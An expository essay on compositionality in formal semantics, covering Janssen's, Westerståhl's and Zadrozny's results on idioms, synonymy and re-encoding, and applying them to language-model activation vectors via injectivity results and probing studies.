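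Janssen warns against reading too much into his result. His proof starts from a complete assignment of meanings, but finding one is the real work of semantics. He also points out that the principle excludes actual proposals. On one account of quantifiers, "something is red" is true if putting some name in place of x in "x is red" yields a true sentence. In the usual grammar of logic, "x is red" is a part of the quantified sentence but "Mars is red" is not, so the account derives the meaning of the whole from sentences that are not its parts. A grammar could count all those sentences as parts, but it would need a rule with infinitely many inputs, which Janssen says nobody had proposed.

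These replies help less with a table of activation vectors, which comes without a grammar. If the analyst may choose any structure, they can choose Janssen's construction, so the vectors will always count as compositional.

### Surface forms or hidden forms

Linguists disagree about which objects have meanings. Under direct compositionality, meanings belong to surface forms, the strings that people say and write. Barker and Jacobson's slogan is that syntax and semantics "work together in tandem". Each syntactic operation has a matching semantic operation, and every expression receives its meaning as soon as the syntax builds it.

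Kracht also requires the whole to contain the material of each part. He observes that if rules can do anything to strings, someone could claim that "compassion" is part of "wrench". His condition excludes Janssen's construction, which relies on erasing and overwriting. It also lets other people check an analysis against the string. But the condition is hard to apply strictly. In Welsh, "am" and "merch" combine to give "am ferch", which has lost the "m" of "merch". Kracht answers that the condition holds at a slightly deeper level of sound, before regular changes occur where words meet.

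Word order causes more trouble. Linguists usually group an English verb with its object, so that "see him" is a constituent. In Gaelic the verb comes first, then the subject, then the object. If constituents must be unbroken stretches of words, the Gaelic verb has to combine with its subject instead. Then either the Gaelic verb "faic" differs in meaning from "see", or the two languages combine the same meanings by different rules. Kracht prefers to let the Gaelic verb and object form a constituent even though the subject comes between them. This keeps the meanings alike, but we can no longer identify constituents by looking for adjacent words.

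The rival policy assigns meanings to derivations or to underlying structures called logical forms. Its best-known motivation is ambiguity. "Somebody loves everybody" can mean that one person loves everyone, or that everyone has someone who loves them. The encyclopedia gives a logical form for each:

- [Somebody 1] [[Everybody 2] [1 loves 2]]
- [Everybody 2] [[Somebody 1] [1 loves 2]]

The numbers mark silent constituents, called traces, in the subject and object positions. Each logical form has exactly one meaning, as the standard definition requires. But the grammar must then include these silent constituents and additional rules for placing them.

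Kracht objects to the numbering. One linguist might write the trace version of "loves" with the numbers 5 and 186, and another with 1001 and 34. They surely have the same concept in mind, but if the numbers are part of the structure, the two phrases can differ in meaning. Kracht also warns against putting semantic information into syntax, because compositionality is trivial if the syntax already contains a full record of the meaning. Defenders of logical forms can answer that they have syntactic evidence for the hidden structure, which Robert May set out in 1977 and 1985.

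A single constituent tree can also have more than one derivation. "John seeks a unicorn" can mean that he seeks a particular unicorn or that any unicorn will do. Janssen says there are no syntactic grounds for giving the sentence two constituent trees, but some grammars derive its single tree in two ways. If meanings are assigned to derivations, each derivation has one meaning, whereas the tree would have two.

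Advocates of surface forms can handle such cases by allowing one string to have several meanings, and by using more complicated word categories and types of meaning instead of silent constituents. Jacobson applied this approach to sentences like "Ann saved her paycheck, but Beth spent it", where "it" means Beth's paycheck. In 1977 she argued that the behavior of such pronouns requires a complex logical form, but she later showed that the same observations fit direct compositionality if the semantics uses no variables. Her textbook, Jacobson (2014), treats many constructions both ways, side by side. According to the encyclopedia, any single piece of data is unlikely to settle the matter.

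The disagreement affects anyone who treats activation vectors as meanings. If a language model is given "somebody loves everybody" without context, it computes the same vector whichever reading the writer intended. If the surface string is the expression, that vector is its meaning. An analyst who prefers logical forms has two expressions but only one vector, and has to decide whether to assign it to both.

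### Trees for a network's vectors

The easiest way to give a network's input a structure is to run a parser on it. Some researchers build the parse trees into the model by training it on sentences annotated with them. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* warns that the parser's errors may carry over into such a model.

 The experiments in that 2026 study cover only English and do not measure how much the quality of the parses matters.

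Using a parser also leaves some choices open. Linguists' trees often have nodes with three or more branches, but earlier compositional syntactic language models often used trees with two branches per node. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) considers both. With two branches per node, "dogs and cats" must contain either "dogs and" or "and cats" as a constituent. The numerals example shows that a choice like this can change the result of a test for compositionality.

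Different syntactic theories also give different trees. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, worked with structural probes. A structural probe is a linear map that researchers train so that the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of links between the words in a tree. The trees came from Universal Dependencies, a common annotation scheme that links words directly to one another. Chen and Chin then compared questions such as these:

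- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, a single link connects the pronoun before the last verb to that verb. But the probes gave a longer distance in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and a shorter one in the "think" question. This held in all 13 language models, in most layers, and the differences were roughly 5 to 20% of the baseline distance.

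Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phase theory, part of Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, which divides sentences into domains called phases. In the "think" question, a phase boundary separates the two words, but they also share an extra phase. The theory predicts a shorter distance only if the sharing outweighs the boundary, so the fit may be less impressive than it looks. Still, the vectors contain distinctions that the dependency distances leave out, and an analyst who imposes only dependency trees will miss them.

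Another option is to infer the trees from the network. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022) describes a method that searches for the binary trees whose bottom-up computation best approximates the outputs of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The method needs no trees from linguists, so it can detect a model that is tree-like according to an unfamiliar syntax. Because some tree will always fit best, even if none fits well, the method also scores how tree-like the computation is.

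McCoy and colleagues compared several candidate structures. In seven language models, they recorded the vector at the period of sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer," and trained a decoder to reproduce each sentence from its vector. They then approximated the vector as a sum of words bound to roles, and checked whether the decoder still produced the right sentence. One set of roles gave each word's position counted from both ends of the sentence. Another gave each word's path to the root of a dependency tree.

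The linear positions worked much better than the tree positions. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the vectors at periods mainly capture word order. The test may be biased toward that result because the decoder had to reproduce every word in order, but they report that follow-up analyses support it.

McCoy and colleagues found something different when one of the seven models, GPT-OSS, performed six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar (including turning active sentences into passive ones). They replaced the model's own vectors for the input and let the model produce the answer. Roles based on the structure relevant to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", gave the best results on all six, with accuracy never more than 2.36 percentage points below the model's normal level. They also edited the vectors for two of the grammar tasks. These edits usually had the intended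 effect when they followed the structure of the sentence, but usually failed when they followed only word order.

So there may be no single answer to which structure a language model gives a sentence, because it can depend on which vectors the researcher examines and what the model is doing. The experimenters also had to propose every set of roles themselves, and a good fit for one set does not rule out the others. For instance, positions counted from both ends can imitate positions counted from the left.

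Elmoznino and colleagues avoid separate trees by leaving any parsing to the meaning function, f. In some of their experiments with artificial languages, f looks up a vector for each word and then works up a tree, applying one linear map for each rule of grammar. The grammar is therefore part of the description of f, which gets longer with each added rule. Jacob Andreas's tree reconstruction error, proposed in 2019, instead relies on parts that the analyst supplies.

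With this approach, the choice between ND and DN no longer matters. A function that receives the whole string 3048 also receives the zero, so it can compute the right value under either bracketing. But f receives symbols, not the meanings of phrases, so its success does not show that the value of 3048 depends on the value of 048 or of any other phrase inside it.

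## Checking whether a composing function exists

Once an analyst has fixed the expressions and their structure, they can check whether a composing function exists. In the toy language, "dogs" and "hounds" are synonyms. If the meanings of its four words are fixed and each of its four sentences can have any one of ten meanings, there are 10,000 ways to assign meanings to the sentences. Only 100 of them have a composing function, because "dogs bark" must mean the same as "hounds bark", and "dogs sleep" the same as "hounds sleep". If "dogs" and "hounds" differed in meaning even slightly, all 10,000 would have one.

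So a language without synonyms can pass the test even if its sentences are given meanings at random. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality in Language* supposes that "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" that the skunk eats. Sentences that share a word then have unrelated meanings, but the list itself serves as a composing function. The article adds that a language that fails the test could pass if it lost a few redundant words. Deleting "hounds" would be enough to make the failing version of the toy language pass.

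Westerståhl argues in *Questions about Compositionality* that phrases like "white wine" show only that the composing function isn't always intersection. Some writers have taken such phrases as counterexamples to compositionality, because the things we call white wine are not the things that are both white and wine. A real counterexample would need a second adjective that applies to exactly the same things as "white" but gives a different result when combined with "wine". Westerståhl knew of no such case.

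### Passing without synonyms

Westerståhl stated the general result in 1998: every one-to-one meaning function is compositional. With no synonyms to swap, it passes the substitution test, and we can write down its composing function:

G(u, v) = m(F(m⁻¹(u), m⁻¹(v))).

This G finds the words that have the two meanings, joins the words and looks up the meaning of the result, so it never has to combine the meanings themselves.

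His second result is that any meaning function at all can become one-to-one. Let the new meaning of each expression be a pair, consisting of the expression and its old meaning:

m′(x) = ⟨x, m(x)⟩.

Different expressions have different pairs, because the first members differ, so m′ is one-to-one and therefore compositional. The second member of each pair is still the old meaning. In the failing version of the toy language, "dogs" now means ⟨dogs, d⟩ and "hounds" means ⟨hounds, d⟩. The composing function can send the first to ⟨dogs bark, p⟩ and the second to ⟨hounds bark, r⟩, which was impossible when both nouns meant d. Westerståhl calls this result completely trivial and included it for that reason. Others had used much more advanced mathematics to argue that compositionality is empty, and he held that their theorems established no more than this one does.

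Some languages cannot have both synonyms and compositionality. The sentence "'Hounds bark' begins with an h" is true and "'Dogs bark' begins with an h" is false, even if "hounds" and "dogs" mean the same thing. Westerståhl proves that if a language can quote its own sentences and describe their spelling, and if sentences that differ in truth value differ in meaning, then its semantics is either one-to-one, with no synonyms, or not compositional. For the standard definition to test something in such a language, one has to set quotation aside or change the definition.

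### Which meanings are fixed in advance

In 1986 the logician Johan van Benthem gave a different argument that compositionality is an empty requirement. Most grammars that linguists and logicians use have what algebraists call a free syntax, in which each structured expression can be built from words in only one way. With such a syntax, one can assign any meanings to the words and pair each syntactic operation with any composing function that takes the right number of inputs. These choices determine exactly one meaning for every other expression, and the result is always compositional. Van Benthem concluded that compositionality on its own "provides no significant constraint upon semantic theory".

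Westerståhl replies that the argument fixes only the meanings of words in advance, whereas real disputes also involve firm judgments about longer expressions. His example is again the man walking in the park. Speakers are sure that adding "He whistles" to each of the two opening sentences produces texts with different meanings. But if the opening sentences are synonyms, every composing function assigns both texts the same meaning. Van Benthem's method would still yield a compositional semantics, but that semantics would be wrong about at least one of the texts.

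One can also fix only the meanings of sentences. Pelletier's *Semantic Compositionality* reports a 1999 result by the philosopher Josh Dever. If a new theory must preserve the meanings of sentences but may assign any meanings to other expressions, a compositional theory is always available, although it has to hide some extra information when it computes a sentence's final meaning. If the words must also keep their meanings, a compositional theory is not always available. The failing toy language has one if "dogs" and "hounds" are allowed to differ in meaning, but not if they must be synonyms while "dogs bark" and "hounds bark" are not.

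### Zadrozny's tables

Janssen's theorem makes any computable assignment of meanings compositional by inventing a new syntax. Zadrozny leaves the syntax alone and replaces the meanings. Write s.t for the expression that results from joining s and t, and let m be any meaning function whatever. He proves that there is a new meaning function µ, whose values are themselves functions, such that

µ(s.t) = µ(s)(µ(t)).

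This equation makes µ compositional because applying the new meaning of the first part to the new meaning of the second gives the new meaning of the whole. The same function also satisfies µ(s)(s) = m(s), which ensures that applying the new meaning of s to the expression s returns the old meaning of s, so no information is lost.

Each new meaning is a table of inputs and outputs. The table for s has one row for its old meaning. It also has a row for every t that can follow s, with the table for t as the input and the table for s.t as the output.

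This example uses only the words "dogs", "hounds" and "bark", with the meanings that made the toy language fail. In each row, an arrow separates the input from the output.

| Expression | Old meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| bark | b | bark → b |
| dogs bark | p | dogs bark → p |
| hounds bark | r | hounds bark → r |
| dogs | d | dogs → d; µ(bark) → µ(dogs bark) |
| hounds | d | hounds → d; µ(bark) → µ(hounds bark) |

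To find the meaning of "dogs bark", the composing function takes the table for "dogs" and finds the row whose input is the table for "bark". That row's output is the table for "dogs bark", which contains p. The same steps starting from "hounds" lead to r. The composing function is now the same in every case, since it only looks up one table in another, but whoever writes the tables must already know what every sentence means.

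If a word can combine with itself, its table must include that same table as an input, which ordinary set theory forbids. Zadrozny therefore uses non-well-founded sets, which may contain themselves, and relies on a theorem that guarantees exactly one solution to the equations for the tables. Westerståhl points out that listing words instead of tables as the inputs would avoid this circularity.

Requiring the meanings to be computable does not exclude the construction. Zadrozny proves that if one program can list the expressions and another can compute their old meanings, a third can produce the tables. He compares his construction to defining a function by stating that f(1) = 32, f(2) = 14732, f(3) = 1 and so on. This defines a function, but he says it is not a definition "we would care much for", and he proposes restricting which functions may count.

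### Two notions of synonymy

In the example, "dogs" and "hounds" started with the same meaning and ended with different tables. Westerståhl objects mainly to this step. The pair of synonyms had shown that the old semantics was not compositional, and the construction removes this counterexample by giving the words different meanings. The only reason it provides for doing so is the convenience of having a compositional semantics.

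Ali Kazmi and Pelletier objected in the same year that the tables are not meanings in the original sense. Pelletier later wrote that they are at best "pointers to meanings", and that Zadrozny has a compositional theory of the pointers. Dever's criticism is similar. The row "dogs → d" is the only part of the table for "dogs" that comes from the word's old meaning, and the calculation of "dogs bark" never uses that row. Replacing d with anything else would still give p. The result depends only on the other rows, which the old meanings of the words do not constrain.

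In *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (2000), Lappin and Zadrozny defend the construction by noting that semanticists have replaced simple meanings with functions since Montague. On some standard theories, for instance, a name stands for a set of sets instead of a person. Lappin and Zadrozny also answer a second objection, from Kazmi and Pelletier, that Zadrozny's reasoning would work equally well if each expression meant itself. They reply that if an expression means itself, we must consult m to find its old meaning, whereas a table already contains the old meaning. This is a fair answer to Kazmi and Pelletier, but Westerståhl's pairs also contain the old meaning and are just as easy to construct.

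In their most important reply, Lappin and Zadrozny distinguish two notions of synonymy. On the first, two expressions are synonyms if they have the same meaning according to ordinary judgment or some earlier theory. On the second, they are synonyms only if either can replace the other in every larger expression without changing its meaning. In the failing toy language, "dogs" and "hounds" are synonyms only in the first sense. No compositional function could give them the same value, so Lappin and Zadrozny deny that giving them different values is arbitrary.

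They add that words that really are interchangeable can keep the same meaning. The original tables do not allow this. Even in the version of the toy language that passes, one table contains "dogs → d" and the other "hounds → d", so the two nouns differ in meaning just because they are spelled differently, as Lappin and Zadrozny acknowledge. They use a variant of Zadrozny's in which the input of that row is a neutral end marker instead of the word, so the two nouns have identical tables whenever they behave identically.

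This variant has a flaw, because a table records only what happens when its expression comes first. Suppose that "bark" and "sleep" had the same old meaning, b, but that "dogs bark" meant p and "dogs sleep" meant q. Nothing can follow either verb, so both verbs would have the same table, containing only the end marker and b. The table for "dogs" would then have two outputs for the same input, so it would not be a function.

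Westerståhl describes a construction by the logician Wilfrid Hodges that avoids the problem. In it, two expressions are equivalent if they have the same original meaning and replacing one with the other inside any larger expression leaves that larger expression acceptable and its original meaning unchanged. The new meaning of an expression is the set of all expressions equivalent to it. These new meanings are compositional because if x and x′ are equivalent, so are F(x, y) and F(x′, y). Any larger expression that contains F(x, y) also contains x, so replacing F(x, y) with F(x′, y) there amounts to replacing x with x′, which by assumption preserves acceptability and original meaning. The same argument works for y.

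Lappin and Zadrozny are right that any meaning function has a compositional refinement, which needs to separate only expressions that behave differently. But this doesn't show that the original function was compositional. Hodges's new meanings group expressions the same way as the old ones only if the old ones already passed the test. In the toy language that fails the test, the new meanings separate "dogs" and "hounds", which the old ones grouped together.

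Lappin and Zadrozny regard keeping the old synonyms as an extra constraint that the standard definition does not mention. The definition doesn't say where the meaning function comes from, but it is about a particular meaning function, so replacing that function changes the question. The definition therefore has content when something independent of the test, such as truth conditions or speakers' judgments, settles which expressions mean the same, but not when the analyst is free to re-encode the meanings until they pass. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still cites Zadrozny's theorem to support the view that compositionality rules out no analyses, but adds Kazmi and Pelletier's warning that a compositional treatment may be possible without being a good idea.

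Re-encoding also differs from improving a theory of meaning. Westerståhl's example is Frege, who held that words in a belief report do not have their usual reference. Frege introduced this idea to make belief reports compositional, but it is also a claim about how such reports work that other philosophers can dispute. Nobody could dispute in the same way the claim that "dogs" means ⟨dogs, d⟩.

Westerståhl concedes to those who call compositionality trivial that the test is trivially easy to pass if meanings are so fine-grained that they include a word's sound or its associations for a speaker. This is because hardly any two expressions would then be synonyms.

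### Language models have almost no synonyms

Activation vectors are extremely fine-grained meanings, so they are not an ideal case for the definition, even though the analyst cannot choose which vectors are equal. An analyst who re-encoded them would no longer be describing the network.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard language model almost certainly gives different vectors to different inputs. ("Injective" means one-to-one.) Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which the state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. It concerns the vector at the last token of a prompt, which the model uses to predict the next token. If the weights start out random and are trained for a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps, then with probability one no two prompts within the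 model's length limit have the same last-token vector.

The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their vectors when the model has weights θ. The model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. A curve drawn on a sheet of paper is such a set, because a point chosen at random from the sheet has probability zero of landing on it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by describing one choice of weights that gives s and s′ different vectors. If the prompts first differ early on, for example, they set an attention head (a component that copies information between positions) so that the last position reads the token where the difference occurs. Randomly chosen weights therefore have probability zero of making the two vectors equal.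 Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair of different prompts gets equal vectors is also zero.

The result also holds after any fixed number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a gradient-descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume, except from starting points that have probability zero. Training therefore has probability zero of moving the weights onto one of these thin sets.

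The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- The step sizes of gradient descent lie between 0 and 1.
- The activation functions are real-analytic. GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
- Weights and activations are real numbers with unlimited precision.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis to the vectors at every layer. He notes that common practices such as clipping weights or gradients and training in low precision fall outside the proof.

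Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from English Wikipedia, two large collections of text and a collection of Python code, and compared the vectors of all pairs, about five billion in total. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart. No pair collided in any model or layer. For four of the models, they report the distance between the closest pair at three depths.

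| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. They also wrote a program that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at all its positions by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, although some were random strings of tokens.

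If no two prompts share a vector, Westerståhl's first result applies, and a composing function exists whatever grammar the analyst imposes. This establishes little, as the numerals in the previous section show. Grammar DN, which builds 348 as 3(48), failed because 48 and 048 have the same value. If the meanings are a language model's vectors, 48 and 048 have different meanings, so DN passes along with ND. The theorem also applies to a model with random weights, so such a model passes even though it has learned nothing about dogs, hounds or numerals.

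There are artificial exceptions. Nikolaou and colleagues observe that if someone gives two words the same input vector, prompts that differ only in those words have identical states. But the words are then interchangeable everywhere, so they cannot produce a violation either.

Taking the model's predictions as the meanings doesn't help, though an analyst might hope that two different states would often lead to the same prediction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends the result to the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token.

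Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. Images vary continuously, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that several transformer operations are not one-to-one on arbitrary continuous inputs. Someone with a table of activations from a vision model can check whether any two rows are identical. With thousands of numbers in each row, many matches would be surprising.

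Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the mathematical result cannot hold exactly for long prompts. Suppose a state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Then there are 2^65,536 possible states but more than 2^67,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of these prompts must share a state. (*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count to bound the number of outputs a model can produce.) This offers little help in running the substitution test, because nobody knows which prompts share a state.

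Coarse rounding of activations produces collisions that researchers can find. von Strauss compared 100,000 texts in models from the Llama and Qwen families and found no collisions at normal precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits, rather than the activations, and found none. The collisions in von Strauss's experiment come from the rounding, so treating those texts as synonyms would reflect the choice of 4 bits more than the model.

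### Near-equality instead of equality

A defender of the definition can reply that exact equality is the wrong standard for vectors, since two nouns whose vectors differ only in the sixth decimal place are effectively synonyms. On this view, the substitution test should require that replacing a part with one that has nearly the same vector leaves the vector of the whole nearly the same.

This proposal is sensible, but it needs a threshold, and the result can change more than once as the threshold rises. For a simple example, suppose each vector is a single number. "Dogs" is 1.00 and "hounds" is 1.01, while "dogs bark" is 3.0 and "hounds bark" is 3.3.

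| Two vectors count as the same if they differ by at most | Nouns the same? | Sentences the same? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | No | No | Passes |
| 0.05 | Yes | No | Fails |
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Passes |

The test is informative only at intermediate thresholds. A very small threshold leaves no synonyms to swap, while a very large one makes every expression a synonym of every other, so that no replacement can make a difference.

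The lower limit is fairly easy to find. Von Strauss calls the smallest distance between any two vectors in a set the margin. A threshold below the margin creates no synonyms, and the collision threshold of 0.000001 is far below every distance in the table of models above. He also proves that no two vectors can become equal if each moves by less than half the margin, because the two moves together are shorter than the distance between the vectors. Rounding moves vectors in this way, so for vectors of 4,096 numbers with a margin of 0.62, rounding every number to the nearest multiple of 0.009 cannot merge any of them.

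No threshold above the margin is an obvious choice. The same threshold also has different effects at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.1 would count at least one pair of prompts as synonyms in the first layer but none in the last. Von Strauss finds that distances grow with depth mainly because the vectors get longer, and that the margins are roughly stable across layers and model sizes after correcting for vector length. A threshold relative to vector length would therefore be better than an absolute one, but someone would still have to choose its size.

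It is also unclear whether nearby vectors belong to expressions with similar meanings. Nikolaou and colleagues found five pairs of prompts with very similar vectors and took this as a hint that their content overlapped. But *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* warns that a search over arbitrary continuous inputs can find one that nearly reproduces a model's output for a text without resembling the text at all. Von Strauss reports that among longer prompts, the pairs that are hardest to tell apart have a smaller difference between their vectors per differing token. A fixed threshold might therefore treat two long prompts as synonyms when they differ only in a "not".

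A less arbitrary standard could use model behavior and count two states as the same if swapping them made no noticeable difference to the model's predictions. But predictions for different prompts also almost always differ slightly, so this standard needs its own threshold.

Near-equality also does not sort expressions into groups of synonyms. With a threshold of 0.05, a word at 1.00 is a synonym of one at 1.04, which is a synonym of one at 1.08, but the first and last are not synonyms. The proof that passing the substitution test guarantees a composing function relied on such groups, because it defined G on meanings that any two synonyms share.

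An analyst can avoid this by dropping synonyms and limiting how fast the composing function may change. The condition would be that, for some number L, the vector of the whole moves at most L times as far as the vector of the part. In the example above, the noun moves by 0.01 and the sentence by 0.3, so L must be at least 30. But any finite collection of expressions with different vectors meets the condition if L is the largest ratio between these two distances in the collection, so the condition excludes nothing until someone sets a maximum for L. The example would fail with a maximum of 10 and pass with a maximum of 50.

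## Excluding idioms and other arbitrary mappings

The standard definition of compositionality does not exclude idioms, because it requires only that a composing function exist, and a function can have special cases. Yet idioms are the usual counterexample to the claim that a language is compositional. Someone who knows the words "kick" and "bucket" cannot work out from them that "kick the bucket" means die, and has to learn the phrase separately, like a new word.

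Zadrozny illustrates this with "high seas", which means the open sea. He takes a language of three words and two phrases and uses his construction, which makes any semantics compositional, to give each expression a table.

| Expression | New meaning |
|---|---|
| wall | wall → its old meaning |
| seas | seas → its old meaning |
| high wall | high wall → a wall that is high |
| high seas | high seas → the open sea |
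| high | high → its old meaning; µ(wall) → µ(high wall); µ(seas) → µ(high seas) |

As before, the composing function only looks up one table in another. The row for "seas" is as valid as the row for "wall", because a function can be defined by cases as well as by a formula. The example hardly needs the tables, since "wall" and "seas" already differ in meaning. A composing function could use their original meanings and map one to a high wall and the other to the open sea.

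Zadrozny adds that the language could also include "building" and other nouns, with a row for each. "High" would then have the same effect on every noun except "seas". People usually have this uniformity in mind when they call ordinary phrases compositional and idioms not, but the definition does not include it. A language with only two phrases has no such pattern, so neither phrase can be an exception to it.

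### Synonyms and ambiguity

A special case for an idiom gives the wrong meaning for a literal phrase whose parts have the same meanings. Suppose "bucket" and "pail" are synonyms. A composing function that maps the meanings of "kick" and "the bucket" to "die" must do the same for "kick the pail", which does not mean "die" in English. A synonym of "kick" would cause the same problem.

Westerståhl (1999), in *On the Compositionality of Idioms*, considers and rejects the argument that idioms such as "kick the bucket" are counterexamples to compositionality. The phrase also has a literal meaning, and a meaning function gives each expression only one meaning, so an analyst has to separate the idiom from the literal phrase before applying the substitution test. The two can then have different derivations. The test compares only expressions that the same rule builds, so the idiom "kick the bucket"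 and the literal phrase "kick the pail" are not a counterexample.

This may look like a trick, since the two versions of "kick the bucket" contain the same words in the same order. Pagin and Westerståhl answer in *Compositionality II* that the definition presupposes unambiguous expressions, and that the phrase would be ambiguous again if both versions had the same parts and were formed by the same rule.

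Westerståhl also thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a single phrase is compositional. Compositionality is a property of a semantics, which assigns meanings to all the expressions of a language. He therefore asks whether a compositional language can acquire an idiom and remain compositional, and he describes three ways it can.

### Three ways to add an idiom

The simplest way to handle the idiom "kick the bucket" is to list it as a single unit that happens to look like a phrase. The rules of grammar operate on strings, so they treat this unit the same way as the literal phrase. "John kicked the bucket" then gets two derivations without any new rule. "Bucket" is not a constituent of the unit, so it cannot be replaced with "pail" in the idiom.

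Listing the idiom as a unit can also explain why "The bucket was kicked by John" does not mean that John died. If the passive rule applies to transitive verbs, it cannot apply to the idiom, which is listed as an intransitive verb. If the rule applies to whole verb phrases, it produces an idiomatic passive, but an analyst who interprets the idiom through the paraphrase "die" can dismiss that passive as meaningless because "die" has no passive.

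However, speakers do put modifiers inside idioms, as in "kick the proverbial bucket", which should be impossible if an idiom is a unit without parts. *Modification in non-combining idioms* finds that idioms of this kind allow modifiers on the words inside them only in certain circumstances, and derives these limits from the fact that the idiomatic reading belongs to the entire verb phrase.

Westerståhl's second method keeps the parts and copies the rule that joins a verb to its object. The copy has the same effect on strings but a different name, so it can have its own composing function. This function returns "die" when its inputs are the meanings of "kick" and "the bucket", and the ordinary result for all other inputs. "Lift the bucket" therefore keeps its ordinary meaning when the copy builds it, but "kick the pail" has to mean "die", because its parts have the same meanings as those of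 the idiom.

Westerståhl considers this unwanted reading relatively harmless. An analyst can also remove it by declaring that "kick the pail" has no meaning when the copied rule builds it. The semantics then passes the test because Westerståhl's definition compares expressions only when both are meaningful. English speakers would still say that "pail" cannot replace "bucket" in the idiom, but that failure no longer counts against compositionality.

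The third method gives the words themselves idiomatic meanings and combines them by the ordinary rules. It suits "pull strings", in which "pull" means something like "use" and "strings" something like "connections". "Strings" keeps this meaning in the passive, as in "Strings were pulled to secure Henry his position". Speakers can also refer back to the strings with a pronoun, as in "Ann's uncle pulled some strings, but they didn't help".

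Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, use this difference to divide idioms into two kinds. In idiomatically combining expressions, such as "pull strings" and "take advantage", each part carries some of the meaning. In "spill the beans", for example, "spill" means divulge and "the beans" means the secret. In idiomatic phrases, such as "kick the bucket" and "saw logs", only the whole phrase carries the meaning. Nunberg and colleagues argue that most syntactic arguments based on idioms are flawed because they treat all idioms as noncompositional. Westerståhl finds the distinction interesting but thinks it misleading to call one kind of idiom compositional and the other not, since a single compositional semantics can contain both.

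If "strings" can have the special meaning "connections", the ordinary rules also allow that meaning in "Mary tried to tie several strings", for which Westerståhl sees no sensible interpretation. He suggests allowing the idiomatic senses of "pull" and "strings" only together. Findlay (2017), in *Multiword Expressions and Lexicalism*, objects more generally to inventing idiom versions of ordinary words. On Findlay's view, idioms behave partly like phrases and partly like single words, but this approach treats them only as phrases.

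Westerståhl proves that all three methods preserve compositionality, under modest assumptions about the original grammar. Any filter that removes unwanted readings preserves it too, provided the parts of every remaining expression keep their meanings. He concludes that idioms pose no particular problem for compositionality.

The proofs do not depend on whether English speakers recognize the phrase as an idiom. An analyst could make "lift the stone" mean "sing" by listing it as a unit. The analyst could then do the same for "lift the bucket" and every other phrase, until the whole language was a list. That language would still be compositional by the standard definition, although knowing some of its phrases would not help anyone understand the rest. So idioms satisfy the definition only because it is so permissive.

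### Restricting the composing function

Zadrozny's first remedy, in 1994, was to allow only functions from some chosen class. He called a semantics "systematic" if its functions belong to that class, but he did not specify the class.

Computability is the best-motivated restriction. Speakers understand new sentences, so there must be some procedure for working out what they mean. Pagin and Westerståhl argue that the usual reasons given for compositionality, from how people learn a language and how they understand new sentences, support only this weaker conclusion. But any finite list is computable, and so is a regular rule with a finite list of exceptions. Westerståhl therefore remarks that requiring computability makes no difference to idioms. Zadrozny's tables are also computable whenever the original meanings are.

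Polynomials are a smaller class, but how much they exclude depends on how complicated they may be. Suppose meanings are numbers and a prefix normally doubles the number after it. It turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 4, but it has the idiomatic result 7 when it is combined with 3. The polynomial

2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)/2

gives 2, 4 and 7, because the added term is zero in both regular cases. Zadrozny notes that a polynomial of unlimited degree can match any values at all on a finite number of expressions. One exception among 100 numbers would need a polynomial of degree 99, which is a lookup table in disguise. If the prefix applied to infinitely many numbers, on the other hand, no polynomial could accommodate even one exception. The restriction therefore accepts any finite list, however arbitrary, and rejects an infinite language for having a single idiom.

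Limiting the degree to 1 makes the test much stricter, as Zadrozny shows with two grammars for numerals. In grammar ND, where a digit follows a numeral, the composing function must have the form aN + bD + c. The numerals 10, 11 and 20 fix a = 10, b = 1 and c = 0, which gives the right value for every other numeral. In grammar DN, where a digit comes before a numeral, 10, 15 and 110 rule out every function of this form. All three begin with the digit 1, and the numerals after it have the values 0, 5 and 10. Going from 0 to 5 raises the total by 5, but going from 5 to 10 raises it by 95, and a function of this form would raise it by the same amount both times.

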